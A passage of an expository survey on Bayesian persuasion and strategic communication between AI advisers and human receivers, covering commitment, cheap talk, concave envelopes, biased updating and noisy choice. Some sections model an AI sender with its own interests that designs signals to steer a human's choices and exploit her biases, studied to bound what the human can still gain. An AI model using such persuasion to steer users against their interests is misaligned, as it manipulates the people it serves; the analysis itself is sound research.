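# Models of the Human Receiver in Strategic Communication with AI Systems: Expected Utility and Its Behavioural Alternatives

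## The signalling game and the expected-utility receiver

Strategic communication is the branch of game theory that studies how an informed party decides what an uninformed party will learn, when both care about what the uninformed party then does. Economists developed its models with prosecutors, lobbyists, schools and salespeople in mind. Computer scientists have since applied them to software that advises people, because such software usually uses data its users don't have, and the firm that provides it chooses how much of that data to show them.

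An online retailer's recommender puts tags on products, and a shopper wants to know whether a product is good but cannot tell by looking. Whether the product is good is the *state*, the retailer is the *sender*, the shopper is the *receiver*, and the tag is the *signal*. A *signalling rule* fixes the probability of each signal in each state. *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (Tang and Ho, 2021) describes a retailer whose inspection labels 80% of satisfactory products "satisfactory" and 90% of unsatisfactory products "unsatisfactory". A shopper who knows both percentages may still not know whether the tag she sees is mistaken. The retailer profits from any sale, so he wants her to buy even when the product is bad.

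A lender's risk score fits the same description. The state is whether an applicant will repay, the receiver is the loan officer, and the signal is the score or a category such as "high risk". The signalling rule is how often the scoring model puts future defaulters and future payers into each category. The only change from the previous example is the sender's payoff, because the designer here may simply want the officer to decide well.

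*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the game its standard form, and *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out the order of moves. The sender picks a signalling rule, and the receiver sees which one he picked. Chance draws the state from a prior that both of them know, then draws a signal according to the rule. The receiver sees the signal and acts. The sender makes no further decisions after choosing the rule, so he cannot replace an unwelcome signal. Economists call this *commitment*. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run on a defendant and must report the results to a judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still convicts 60% of the time.

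### Solving the running example

Tang and Ho recast the courtroom as a neutral task with states X and Y and signals R (red) and B (blue). Let the prior probability of X be 0.4. The receiver earns 1 if her choice matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver chooses X. In the shop, X means the product is good, and choosing X means buying it.

Without a signal, the receiver always chooses Y because it is more likely, and is right 60% of the time. The sender gets nothing. If the sender reveals the state, the receiver is always right and chooses X in the 40% of cases where X is the true state.

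The sender can do better than either. He should always send R in state X, since sending B there would only waste a case in which he has the truth on his side. In state Y he sends R with some probability q, and Bayes' rule gives the receiver's posterior after R:

P(X | R) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

The receiver chooses X after R if her posterior probability of X is at least 0.5, her acceptance threshold. This holds as long as q, the probability that the sender sends R when X is false, is at most 2/3. Up to that limit, the sender's payoff is the overall frequency of R, 0.4 + 0.6q, so he sets q = 2/3. He then sends R in 80% of cases, and the posterior is exactly 0.5 after R and 0 after B. The receiver therefore chooses X 80% of the time, though both parties know that X is true only 40% of the time.

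After B, which comes up in 20% of cases, she chooses Y and is always right. After R, in the other 80%, she chooses X and is right half the time. Her overall accuracy is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the same as if she ignored the signals and always chose Y. The signal does carry information, since B is conclusive proof of Y, but it doesn't improve her accuracy because X is no more likely than Y after R.

| What the receiver learns | How often she chooses X | How often she is right |
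|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| An 80%/90% inspection | 38% | 86% |
| The state itself | 40% | 100% |
| The sender's best rule | 80% | 60% |

For any q up to two thirds, the receiver's accuracy is 1 − 0.6q and the sender's payoff is 0.4 + 0.6q. The two add up to 1.4, so any gain the sender makes from false R signals equals the loss in the receiver's accuracy.

At a posterior of 0.5 the receiver is indifferent, and the solution has her choose X because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, mostly for mathematical convenience, that she breaks ties in the sender's favour. A cautious sender can set q at 0.65, which raises the posterior to about 0.506 and gives her a strict reason to choose X. She then chooses X 79% of the time instead of 80%, so the tie-breaking assumption hardly matters for this receiver.

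### What commitment buys

Now suppose the retailer chooses the tag after seeing the product, with no rule to bind him and no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced this model, known as *cheap talk*. If shoppers bought whenever they saw R, he would put R on everything. R would then carry no information, the posterior after R would stay at 0.4, and nobody would buy. The only equilibrium outcome is the one without a signal. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) reports the same result for the prosecutor, who gets no convictions with cheap talk, 30% with full disclosure and 60% with commitment.

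Other games fall between these two. In verifiable disclosure, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced separately in 1981, the sender may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In the running example, a retailer with proof of quality would show it, and a shopper who saw no proof would infer that the retailer had none, so the result would be full disclosure. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the extremes of a continuum, between which senders can lie but bear a cost for it. In Spence's 1973 signalling model, the signal is costly, and it is informative because it costs some senders less than others. Education, for example, can indicate ability if able people find it easier to acquire. In all these games the sender already knows the state when he speaks, so in equilibrium he must have no reason to send a different signal. Commitment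 removes that condition. Kamenica and Gentzkow can therefore show that a sender does at least as well with commitment as in any alternative communication game, so their solution gives an upper bound on the sender's payoff even where commitment is doubtful.

A result of Kamenica and Lin shows when the bound is out of reach. With finitely many states and actions, and setting aside knife-edge preferences, the sender benefits from commitment exactly when a committed sender gains from randomising. The retailer does gain, by randomising when the product is bad. If a regulator let him commit but banned randomising, his best rule would be full disclosure, which would give him 40%. Kamenica and Lin point out that a school that gains from committing to a grading policy would rather give different grades to students who are identical in every respect that matters to it or to employers. The same would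 apply to a lender's scoring policy. With two actions and many states, commitment has value for roughly three quarters of all possible preference profiles.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's real-world examples of commitment include legal duties to disclose, drug trials whose design the sponsor must register before any data come in, and organisations held to a procedure by contract or reputation. Kamenica adds that the model still holds if a school knows every student's ability before it sets its grading policy, provided the student body is large and the policy is public. A deployed recommender is in much the same position, because one program tags thousands of products and anyone who compares tags with outcomes can work out its error rates, though an individual shopper may not believe them.

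### Averages, envelopes and recommendations

The running example was small enough to solve by hand. The general method rests on the fact that a Bayesian receiver's posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the signals that lead to them, average to the prior. In the example, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. This holds in general because the probability of R times the posterior of X after R is the probability that R and X occur together, and summing over all signals gives the total probability of X. A sender therefore cannot change the receiver's average belief. He can only spread her beliefs around that average, so any signal that makes X more credible must be balanced by another that makes it less credible.

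Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior, and they prove that the sender can produce any such distribution. In their construction, the probability of sending a signal in a given state is the state's posterior probability after that signal, times the signal's overall probability, divided by the state's prior. For R in state Y this gives 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or two thirds, as before.

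The sender's problem can then be solved on a graph with the posterior probability of X on the horizontal axis and the sender's payoff on the vertical. In the running example, the payoff is 0 to the left of 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 onwards. A rule with two signals picks out two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior, and the sender's expected payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. In the example, the prior is 0.4 and the best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), which gives an expected payoff of 0.8. The sender's highest achievable payoffs across all priors form the *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph. Here it rises from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. Kamenica traces the technique to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control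 and Disarmament Agency, amid concern that American negotiating behaviour might give the Soviet side information about the American arsenal.

For the lender, by contrast, full disclosure is optimal if the designer of the risk score wants only that the officer decide correctly. His payoff at posterior μ is then the larger of μ and 1 − μ, which is V-shaped with its minimum at 0.5. The concave envelope of this payoff is flat at 1, and the sender reaches it by revealing the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that full disclosure is optimal when the sender's payoff is convex in the posterior, and that no disclosure is optimal when it is concave. A designer who shares the receiver's aims therefore has no reason to blur or simplify the score unless the receiver departs from the standard theory.

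The same graph shows what a sender loses without commitment. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who, like the retailer, want the same thing in every state. Without commitment, such a sender would drop any message that earned him less than another. All the messages he uses must therefore be worth the same to him, so he can join points on the graph only by horizontal lines. His best payoff is given by the *quasiconcave* envelope. In the running example, the payoff steps up once and never comes down, so no horizontal line helps, and cheap talk is worth 0, compared with 0.8 under commitment.

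Cheap talk can benefit the sender when the receiver has more actions to choose from. In Lipnowski and Ravid's illustration, a lawmaker may keep the status quo or pass one of two reforms. Exactly one reform is good, with equal probability, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank advising him earns 0 from the status quo, 1 from the first reform and 2 from the second. In its best equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is not. This recommendation leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure and therefore indifferent, and he follows it half the time. Either recommendation is then worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to misreport. The think tank gains credibility by making its favoured recommendation less informative. If it could commit to the same rule, it would earn 5/3,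 because the lawmaker could then follow the favoured recommendation every time.

The retailer needs only one signal for each action the shopper might take. Suppose the recommender used two different tags, one leaving her at a posterior of 0.5 and the other at 0.7, and she buys on both. If the retailer merges the tags, her posterior lands somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 and she still buys, because an action that is best at two beliefs is also best at any mixture of them. Once all signals that lead to the same action are merged, each remaining signal amounts to a recommendation that she follows. The argument requires her valuation of an action to be linear in probabilities, as it is under expected utility, and it can fail for people who weigh risk in other ways.

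Kamenica and Gentzkow establish two more properties of the optimal rule, both visible in the running example. The receiver is certain she is right whenever she takes the action the sender likes least. Apart from special cases, she is indifferent between the action he wants and some other action when she takes the one he wants. The sender gives her only just enough evidence to choose it, so how well the rule works depends on how accurately it models her.

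### Four assumptions in one receiver

Kamenica describes the receiver as mechanically applying Bayes' rule and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Tang and Ho divide the receiver's task into two stages, updating a belief and acting on it. A finer division is more useful here because four separate things must be true of a shopper for her to buy 80% of the time.

The receiver has to know the signalling rule and believe that the sender follows it. A shopper who never saw the inspection's error rates, or who saw them but suspects the retailer of tagging everything R, cannot use the tag to arrive at a probability of 0.5, however good she is at the calculation.

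She also has to update by Bayes' rule. Even if she trusts the published rates completely, she may update too little. If she starts at 0.4 and moves nine tenths of the way to the Bayesian posterior of 0.5, she ends up at 0.49 and does not buy. The retailer's payoff from her then falls from 0.8 to zero because of an error of one percentage point.

Then she has to value the options by expected utility, weighting each payoff by its probability and adding the results. A person can hold the correct belief of 0.5 and still not value the options this way. If a bad purchase feels to her like a loss, while a missed bargain feels only like no gain, even odds will not persuade her to buy.

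The expected-utility receiver also has to choose without error. People misread screens, lose patience and click the wrong button, so even a shopper who knows the rule, updates correctly and weighs the outcomes as the theory prescribes may occasionally pick the worse option.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the other three hold, and each failure can produce the same observation, a shopper who sees R and does not buy. A retailer who expected sales of 80% and got 50% could not tell from the sales figures which assumption had failed, and he would need to know because the remedies differ. Sending R less often in state Y raises the posterior and would persuade the shopper who stops at 0.49, but not one who doesn't believe the published rates. An outside audit might convince the second shopper, but it would not prevent anyone from clicking the wrong button by mistake.

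### What the receiver can count on

Free information cannot lower the expected utility of a receiver who meets all four conditions. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that I. J. Good published the well-known proof in 1967, but Frank Ramsey had reached it earlier in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it in a 1931 paper. To prove the result, let a* be the action the receiver would take with no signal. After each signal, she picks the best action given her new belief, which is at least as good as a* given that same belief. Averaged over all signals, her choices are therefore worth at least as much as a*. Because posteriors average to the prior, the average value of a* equals its value before any signal arrived. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to uncertain evidence.

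The guarantee requires the signal to be free, meaning that receiving it takes none of her money or time, causes her no worry and does not change the state. It also requires her to know the sender's rule. If she took every R as proof of X, the sender could always send R. She would then always choose X and be right 40% of the time, compared with 60% if she ignored the signal. The expected-utility receiver is right at least 60% of the time, and exactly 60% when a self-interested sender uses the rule that is best for the sender.

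In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how far above the floor the receiver can get when the sender is an AI system with its own interests. In their model, the state is a string of n bits. The human guesses every bit and scores one point for each correct guess. The AI system observes the whole string, commits to a signalling rule, and scores one point for each bit that the human guesses to be 1, whatever its true value. With a single bit, this is the running example, where 1 stands for X.

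R₀ is the human's score from the prior alone, and R_max is her best score under any rule that is optimal for the sender. R_max is at most (n + R₀)/2, where n is the number of bits. Since guessing from the prior gets at least half the bits right, R_max is at most one and a half times R₀.

The proof generalises the sum of 1.4 found earlier. On each bit, the human's point for a correct guess and the sender's point for a guess of 1 add up to at most 1 plus the true value of the bit. Over the whole string, the two scores therefore sum to at most n + P, where P is the expected number of 1s. So if the sender can secure a high score, the human's must be low, and Yachbes and Tardos give a trick that always earns him a fairly high one. He draws a decoy string from the prior and shows the human both the real string and the decoy, without saying which is which. Wherever either string has a 1, she is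 willing to guess 1, because the chance that the bit is 1 is at least one half. The trick earns the sender at least (M + P)/2, where M is what he could get if he could persuade her about each bit separately (in the running example M is 0.8). His optimal rule earns at least as much, so the human's score is at most n + P − (M + P)/2, which gives the bound because R₀ equals n + P − M.

The human can gain from the AI system only if the bits are correlated. If they are independent, the sender can persuade the human about each bit separately, as the retailer does with each product, and R_max equals R₀. The running example has only one bit, so its receiver stays at 60%. Correlation constrains the sender because a signal that makes one bit look like a 1 may reveal the value of another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit prior under which the human expects 3.1 correct guesses without the AI system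 and can reach 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The sender gets 5 points instead of the 5.8 that separate persuasion would give, a loss equal to the human's gain of 0.8. The largest possible ratio is between 1.26 and 1.5, and Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open.

The factor of 3/2 is an upper limit on how much a user can benefit. Despite the paper's title, she is guaranteed only R₀, the floor that follows from Good's theorem. R_max is also optimistic, because it assumes that when several rules suit the sender equally, the sender uses the one she would prefer. The model has a single sender who knows everything. Yachbes and Tardos contrast it with work by Collina and colleagues (2025), in which competition among several differently misaligned AI systems can serve a human about as well as one aligned system, if her utility is close to some weighted mix of theirs. The most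 restrictive assumption is probably that accuracy is additive, so every bit counts equally and being right about one is worth no more for being right about another. This fits a checklist of separate yes-or-no questions but not a medical diagnosis, where reading four of six findings correctly may still lead to the wrong treatment. Yachbes and Tardos note that their proofs would need different arguments if the bits interacted.

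## People who misjudge what a signal shows

The shopper who stopped at 0.49 instead of 0.5 erred only by updating too little. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, De Clippel and Zhang (2020) work out how such mistakes change the signalling game. They assume that the sender is Bayesian and only the receiver errs, reasoning that someone who puts effort into persuading will probably also put effort into getting the probabilities right.

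### Formulas for a distorted belief

Let ν be the Bayesian posterior after a signal. Under *affine distortion*, the receiver ends up at

felt belief = χν* + (1 − χ)ν

where ν* is a reference belief and χ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of its pull. The shopper at 0.49 has χ = 0.1 and the prior as her reference belief. This pattern is *conservatism*, which Ward Edwards described in 1968: people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. Other reference beliefs represent other biases. If ν* gives every state the same probability, she smooths her beliefs towards even odds. If it puts all its weight on the state that looked likelier at the start, she has a form of confirmation bias.

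*Motivated updating* gives a reason for the pull. The receiver dislikes holding a belief far from ν*, but she also dislikes straying from the evidence, so she chooses the belief μ that maximises some utility function U(μ, ν, ν*). Suppose her total discomfort is k times the squared distance from μ to ν*, plus the squared distance from μ to ν. Her best compromise is then (kν* + ν)/(1 + k), which is affine distortion with χ = k/(1 + k). With other utility functions, the pull can vary with the evidence. In a version by Hagmann and Loewenstein, the reference belief is the prior and the receiver picks a new χ after each signal. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2020) studies a related receiver, who forms wishful beliefs.

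The most common formula in this literature is the one David Grether published in 1980. It keeps the shape of Bayes' rule but puts an exponent a on the prior and an exponent b on the likelihood, the probability of the signal in a given state:

felt P(X | s) = P(s | X)^b P(X)^a / [P(s | X)^b P(X)^a + P(s | Y)^b P(Y)^a]

It is easier to use in terms of odds:

felt odds of X = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

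Both exponents equal 1 for a Bayesian. If a is below 1, the receiver gives too little weight to how common X was before the signal, an error called *base-rate neglect*. If a is above 1, she gives it too much weight. A receiver with b below 1 *under-infers* from the signal, and one with b above 1 *over-infers*. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses all three models to instruct language models that stand in for human receivers.

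Conservatism and under-inference both make a receiver update too little, but they differ when the evidence is conclusive. Suppose a signal proves that the product is good. A conservative shopper with χ = 0.3 ends up with a belief of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.82. An under-inferring shopper ends up with a belief of 1, because the signal's likelihood under Y is zero, and zero raised to any positive power is zero.

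### The receiver who moves too little

In the running example with χ = 0.3 and the prior as the reference belief, the receiver's felt belief after R is 0.12 + 0.7ν, where ν is the Bayesian posterior. She chooses X if her felt belief is at least 0.5, so her acceptance threshold for ν is 0.38/0.7, or about 0.543. Under the baseline rule, with q = 2/3, ν is only 0.5 after R and her felt belief is 0.47. She therefore chooses Y after either signal, and the retailer sells nothing.

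If he knows her bias, he can lower q to 0.56, which raises the posterior after R to 0.543. R then appears in 74% of cases, and she chooses X each time it does. That is six percentage points less often than he could get a Bayesian shopper to choose X. She is now right 66% of the time instead of 60%, because her reluctance forces him to give her better evidence.

A stronger pull helps her more until χ reaches 5/6. Her threshold is 0.4 + 0.1/(1 − χ), so at χ = 0.5 it is 0.6 and she is right 73% of the time. At χ = 5/6 it is 1, so the retailer has to reveal the state and she is never wrong. Past 5/6 even proof doesn't persuade her, so he sells nothing and her accuracy falls back to 60%. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar pattern for a product whose quality can take any value between 0 and 1. A rational consumer buys too often under the firm's optimal rule, and a bias against the product can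 raise her average payoff as far as the full-information optimum. In their example, the ideal bias is weaker than one that would make her impossible to persuade.

The retailer may not know which shoppers are biased. Suppose some are Bayesian and the rest have χ = 0.3. Under the baseline rule he sells to the Bayesians 80% of the time and never to the others, while under the adapted rule he sells to everyone 74% of the time. He should use the baseline rule only if more than 92% of his shoppers are Bayesian.

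Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, prove more generally that small mistakes have little effect on the payoff a sender can achieve. They assume that the receiver's felt belief is always close to the Bayesian posterior and that each of her actions is the single best one in some state. A sender who leaves a small margin above the threshold can then guarantee himself almost his standard payoff, whatever form the mistakes take. No rule can earn him much more than the standard payoff, even if all her mistakes go his way. When mistakes are larger, their direction matters a great deal.

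### The receiver who neglects the base rate

Now let a = 0.5 and b = 1. The prior odds of X are 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and the receiver treats them as their square root, about 0.816. The likelihood ratio of R is 1/q, because the sender always sends R in state X. Her felt odds after R are therefore 0.816/q, and she chooses X if q is at most 0.816.

The retailer can now put R on 82% of bad products. R then appears on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.816 = 89% of all products, and she chooses X every time she sees it. She is right 1 − 0.6 × 0.816 = 51% of the time, less than the 60% she would get with no signal. A Bayesian who saw the same R would put the probability that X is right at 0.449 and choose Y.

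A retailer who mistook this shopper for a Bayesian would lose little. Under the baseline rule, her felt belief reaches 0.55, so she still buys 80% of the time, only nine percentage points below what he could achieve with a rule designed for how she updates.

For any exponents a and b, the highest workable q in this example is (2/3)^(a/b). Only the ratio a/b matters, so a receiver who squares the likelihood (b = 2) behaves the same as one who takes the square root of the prior odds.

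| Receiver | Highest q at which she follows R | How often she chooses X | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.67 | 80% | 60% |
| Conservative, χ = 0.3 | 0.56 | 74% | 66% |
| Conservative, χ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 67% | 73% |
| Under-inference, b = 0.5 | 0.44 | 67% | 73% |
| Base-rate neglect, a = 0.5 | 0.82 | 89% | 51% |
| Over-inference, b = 2 | 0.82 | 89% | 51% |

### When free information does harm

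The guarantee that Good's theorem gives the expected-utility receiver does not hold for the receivers in the last two rows. The proof assumes that the receiver picks the best action for the Bayesian posterior after each signal. These receivers instead pick the best action for a felt belief, and after R that action is wrong.

Some biases preserve the guarantee that persuasion never leaves a receiver worse off than no persuasion. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guarantee holds if her only bias is a pull towards the prior. To see why, let a* be the action she would take on the prior alone, and suppose she prefers another action after some signal. Her felt belief is a mixture of the prior and the Bayesian posterior, so the difference in expected utility she sees between the two actions is the same mixture of the differences under those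 two beliefs. Under the prior, a* is at least as good. For her to prefer the other action, it must therefore be at least as good as a* under the Bayesian posterior. So whenever she switches away from a*, a Bayesian would also be right to switch, whatever rule the sender uses.

The argument fails if the pull is towards something other than the prior. Suppose a loyal customer's reference belief is that the brand's products are always good, so ν* = 1, and χ = 0.3. A tag that the retailer puts on everything leaves ν at 0.4, but her felt belief becomes 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58, so she buys every time and is right 40% of the time. De Clippel and Zhang point out that for such a person, an uninformative signal differs from no signal. Without a signal, she would have stayed at 0.4 and not bought.

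A designer who wants only that the receiver decide well also has to be careful, because a more informative signal can make her decisions worse. Suppose q falls from 1, where R carries no information, to 0, where the signals reveal the state. The receiver with a = 0.5 at first chooses Y regardless of the signal and is right 60% of the time. When q reaches 0.82, she starts to follow R, and her accuracy drops to 51%. It recovers to 60% only at q = 2/3 and then climbs to 100%. *Inform and persuade* (2026) examines a benevolent expert who advises a biased agent, and likewise finds that better information can be detrimental but full disclosure is still optimal. An AI system often cannot offer full disclosure, because its own predictions are uncertain. If the best it can manage is q = 0.75, this receiver is right 55% of the time with its help and 60% without.

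### Why the concave envelope survives

For all these receivers, the felt belief depends on the signal only through the Bayesian posterior. De Clippel and Zhang say that an updating rule with this property *systematically distorts* beliefs. For each prior, a function D turns any Bayesian posterior ν into a felt belief D(ν), no matter which signalling rule produced ν.

For this class, the sender can still use the graphical method, but he has to redraw the graph. He still chooses a spread of Bayesian posteriors that average to the prior, because the receiver's errors do not change how often each signal occurs in each state. But when the Bayesian posterior is ν, she acts on D(ν), so the new graph must show, above each ν, the payoff he gets when she believes D(ν). The concave envelope of this graph gives his best payoff. In the running example, the step moves from 0.5 to 0.543 for the conservative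 receiver and to 0.449 for the one who neglects the base rate. The sender's best payoff is the height, at the prior, of the line from the origin to the top of the step, which is 0.4/0.543 = 0.74 with the conservative receiver and 0.4/0.449 = 0.89 with the one who neglects the base rate.

An updating rule belongs to the class exactly when the receiver forms the same belief after any two signals whose likelihoods are proportional. For example, suppose one tag appears on 80% of good products and 10% of bad ones, and another on 8% of good products and 1% of bad ones. Each tag is eight times as likely on a good product as on a bad one, so a receiver who follows a rule in the class forms the same belief after seeing either. The Grether model belongs to the class because a common factor in the likelihoods cancels out. Bayesian updating from a prior that differs from the sender's also belongs. Kobayashi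 (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, writes that the theory of non-Bayesian updating has recently converged on this class, and studies persuasion of such receivers over time.

With some receivers in this class, the sender cannot merge signals that lead to the same action without changing what the receiver does. For example, a technician who over-infers with b = 2 squares the likelihoods of each signal. She knows that one of three parts has failed, each with equal probability. She replaces part 1 if she is at least 60% sure it is faulty, opens up the other two if she is sure it is not, and otherwise waits. A diagnostic tool names one of the two sound parts at random. If it names part 2 or part 3, she puts the probability that part 1 is faulty at one half and waits. If the tool instead replaces these two messages with a single recommendation to wait, it sends that recommendation every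 time part 1 is faulty and half the time when another part is. She squares these likelihoods to get 1, 1/4 and 1/4, so she puts the probability for part 1 at two thirds and replaces it, whereas a Bayesian would still put it at one half and wait.

With two states, merging is safe as long as D is increasing, so the retailer is unaffected. With three or more states and a one-to-one D, de Clippel and Zhang show that merging is always safe only if D maps straight lines to straight lines. Affine distortions meet this condition except at the extreme χ = 1, but Grether rules with b other than 1 do not. Even when merging is not always safe, the sender never needs more signals than there are states.

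### Updating rules outside the class

The concave-envelope method fails when a receiver can end up with different beliefs after the same Bayesian posterior. One of de Clippel and Zhang's examples is a receiver who learns nothing unless the signalling rule always reveals the state. A B proves that the product is bad under both the retailer's baseline rule and full disclosure, but her belief that it is good stays at 0.4 under the first and falls to 0 under the second. The sender's payoff at ν = 0 therefore depends on the rest of the rule, so he has no single payoff graph whose envelope he could take.

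People who combine several pieces of evidence incorrectly often fall outside the class too. De Clippel and Zhang consider two equally likely states and a pair of reports that is equally probable in both, so the Bayesian posterior is one half. Each report on its own favours the first state. A receiver with *correlation neglect* treats the reports as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios. She gives the first state a probability between 69% and 80%, depending on how the sender arranges the other possible pairs. A receiver who updates on each report separately and averages the results gives it between 60% and 67%.

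Correlation neglect gives a sender unusual power. If he shows the receiver K copies of one report and she counts each as new evidence, she behaves like a Grether receiver with b = K. In the running example, two copies of the tag let the retailer sell 89% of the time, and five copies about 95%. The exponent b depends on how many copies he sends, so no fixed D describes her. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin proved in 2018 that with enough components a sender can come close to his best conceivable payoff.

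In other models, ν alone does not determine the felt belief. In Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmation bias, the receiver sometimes misreads a signal that contradicts her view as one that supports it, so one Bayesian posterior can lead to two felt beliefs. In some models of limited attention, how much the receiver takes in depends on what is at stake for her.

### No bias suits every sender

De Clippel and Zhang prove that receivers cannot be ranked in general by how easy they are to persuade. For any two distinct updating rules in the class with one-to-one distortion functions, which includes Bayes' rule, the sender does better against the first rule in some game and against the second in another.

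The proof compares two receivers, Ann and Beth, who form different felt beliefs at some Bayesian posterior. It constructs a game in which only one action can benefit the sender, and that action appeals only to a receiver who holds exactly Ann's felt belief. Beth may also reach that felt belief, but only from a different Bayesian posterior. Under the game's payoffs, the action benefits the sender at Ann's posterior but not at Beth's, so he gains from Ann and gets nothing from Beth. Swapping their roles gives a game in which he gains only from Beth.

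Such games are contrived, and a sender with simpler aims can rank some receivers. A sender who wants the same action in every state, as the retailer does, always does at least as well against a less conservative receiver. But base-rate neglect can help or hurt him. It helped the retailer above because good products were the minority. Suppose instead that 60% of products are good and the shopper wants to be 80% sure before she buys. A Bayesian would buy 75% of the time under the retailer's best rule. The shopper with a = 0.5 would buy 72% of the time, because she underrates a base rate that now favours the retailer.

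De Clippel and Zhang also give a fairly natural case in which the sender prefers a conservative receiver. A manager can drop a new venture or assign it to Abe or Bob. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad, and Abe gathers the information about it. He gains 1 from running a good venture, loses 2 from running a bad one, and gets nothing if he does not run it. The manager switches to Bob once she is more than 80% sure that the venture is good. With a rational manager, Abe must stop at a posterior of 0.8, and his expected payoff is 0.25. With a manager who has χ = 0.1, Abe can raise the posterior to 5/6 before she feels more than 80% sure. He then avoids more of the bad ventures without losing the good ones to Bob, and his expected payoff rises to 0.3.

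### Inferring a bias from choices

A sender who wants to adapt his rule has to find out how biased the receiver is, and he usually sees her choices, not her beliefs. *Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure χ from those choices when the receiver's beliefs are pulled towards the prior. Its main evidence that people update in roughly this way is Tang and Ho's experimental data, discussed later.

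To test whether χ is above or below τ, the sender picks a signal that would leave a receiver with exactly that bias indifferent. For τ = 0.3 in the running example, this is the adapted rule from earlier, with q = 0.56 and a posterior of 0.543 after R. The receiver's bias is at most 0.3 if she chooses X after R, and at least 0.3 if she chooses Y. He learns nothing from a B, since she then chooses Y whatever her bias, so he repeats the rule until an R comes up. R has a probability of about 0.74 in each round, so this takes about 1.36 rounds on average. Chen and colleagues prove that no other procedure is faster, even one that changes the rule as it goes.

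Repeated tests narrow down the size of the bias. Suppose χ is 0.3 and the sender first tests 0.5. The receiver chooses X, so he tests 0.25. She chooses Y, so he tests 0.375 and then 0.3125, and she chooses X both times. After these four informative signals, he knows that χ lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. On average, he needs fewer than six products to get this far.

With more states and actions, a linear program finds the fastest test. If the receiver has alternatives on every side of her default action, the sender may be able to design a rule in which every signal is informative, so that one round is enough. No test exists for a level of bias so high that even proof would not change the receiver's action, which in the running example means any level above 5/6.

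A retailer would rather not give up sales to run tests. Pan and colleagues study a sender who learns χ while he is persuading, and their main observation is that he loses more sales by underestimating χ than by overestimating it. Suppose χ is 0.3 again. If he designs the rule for 0.35, he gives slightly more evidence than he needs to and sells 72% of the time instead of 74%. If he designs it for 0.25, her felt belief after R is 0.493 and he sells nothing. He should therefore begin with a rule strong enough for the most biased receiver he could persuade and weaken the evidence in small steps. When she first refuses after an R, he knows that her bias lies between the last two values he tried. He returns to the higher value, which still persuaded her, and continues with much smaller steps.

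Pan and colleagues measure the sender's total shortfall compared with a sender who knew χ from the start. Their bound on this shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds under repeated halving, but only with the logarithm of that logarithm under the cautious method. They prove that no method can achieve slower growth.

Both procedures depend on strong assumptions. The sender must know the receiver's prior. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the test becomes impossible if the receiver's prior and preferences are both unknown. The receiver must also choose without error, because a single choice settles each comparison.

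The test also depends on an assumption about the form of the bias. A shopper who starts to buy when the Bayesian posterior reaches 0.6 may be conservative with χ = 0.5, may under-infer with b = 0.5, or may be a Bayesian who wants to be 60% sure before she buys. De Clippel and Zhang show that the last kind of explanation is available for any affine distortion, since a receiver with such a distortion acts like a Bayesian with different preferences.

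Changing the stakes separates the first two explanations, but changing the prior does not, because both predict the same threshold at every prior as long as she buys at even odds. If the price rises until she has to feel 80% sure to buy, the conservative shopper will not buy even with proof, because proof brings her belief only to 0.7. The under-inferring shopper will buy once the Bayesian posterior reaches 0.96.

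## People who choose with some error

The receivers in the previous section misjudge probabilities but choose consistently. A real shopper may buy a product on Monday and pass it over on Tuesday, even though the tag is the same. The usual model of such inconsistency is *quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. The receiver knows the signalling rule and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She errs only in choosing an action, and does so less often when one action is clearly better.

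### From noisy utilities to a formula

Suppose a random shock ε disturbs the receiver's valuation of each action when she chooses. She picks the action for which β times expected utility, plus ε, is highest. The shocks are independent, and each follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a shock no larger than z is exp(−exp(−z)).

Let D be β times the expected utility of X minus β times that of Y. The receiver chooses X if the shock to Y is no larger than the shock to X plus D. If the shock to X is z, this has probability exp(−exp(−z − D)). Averaging over z, whose density is exp(−z) × exp(−exp(−z)), and substituting w = exp(−z) gives

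P(chooses X) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−w(1 + exp(−D))) dw = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

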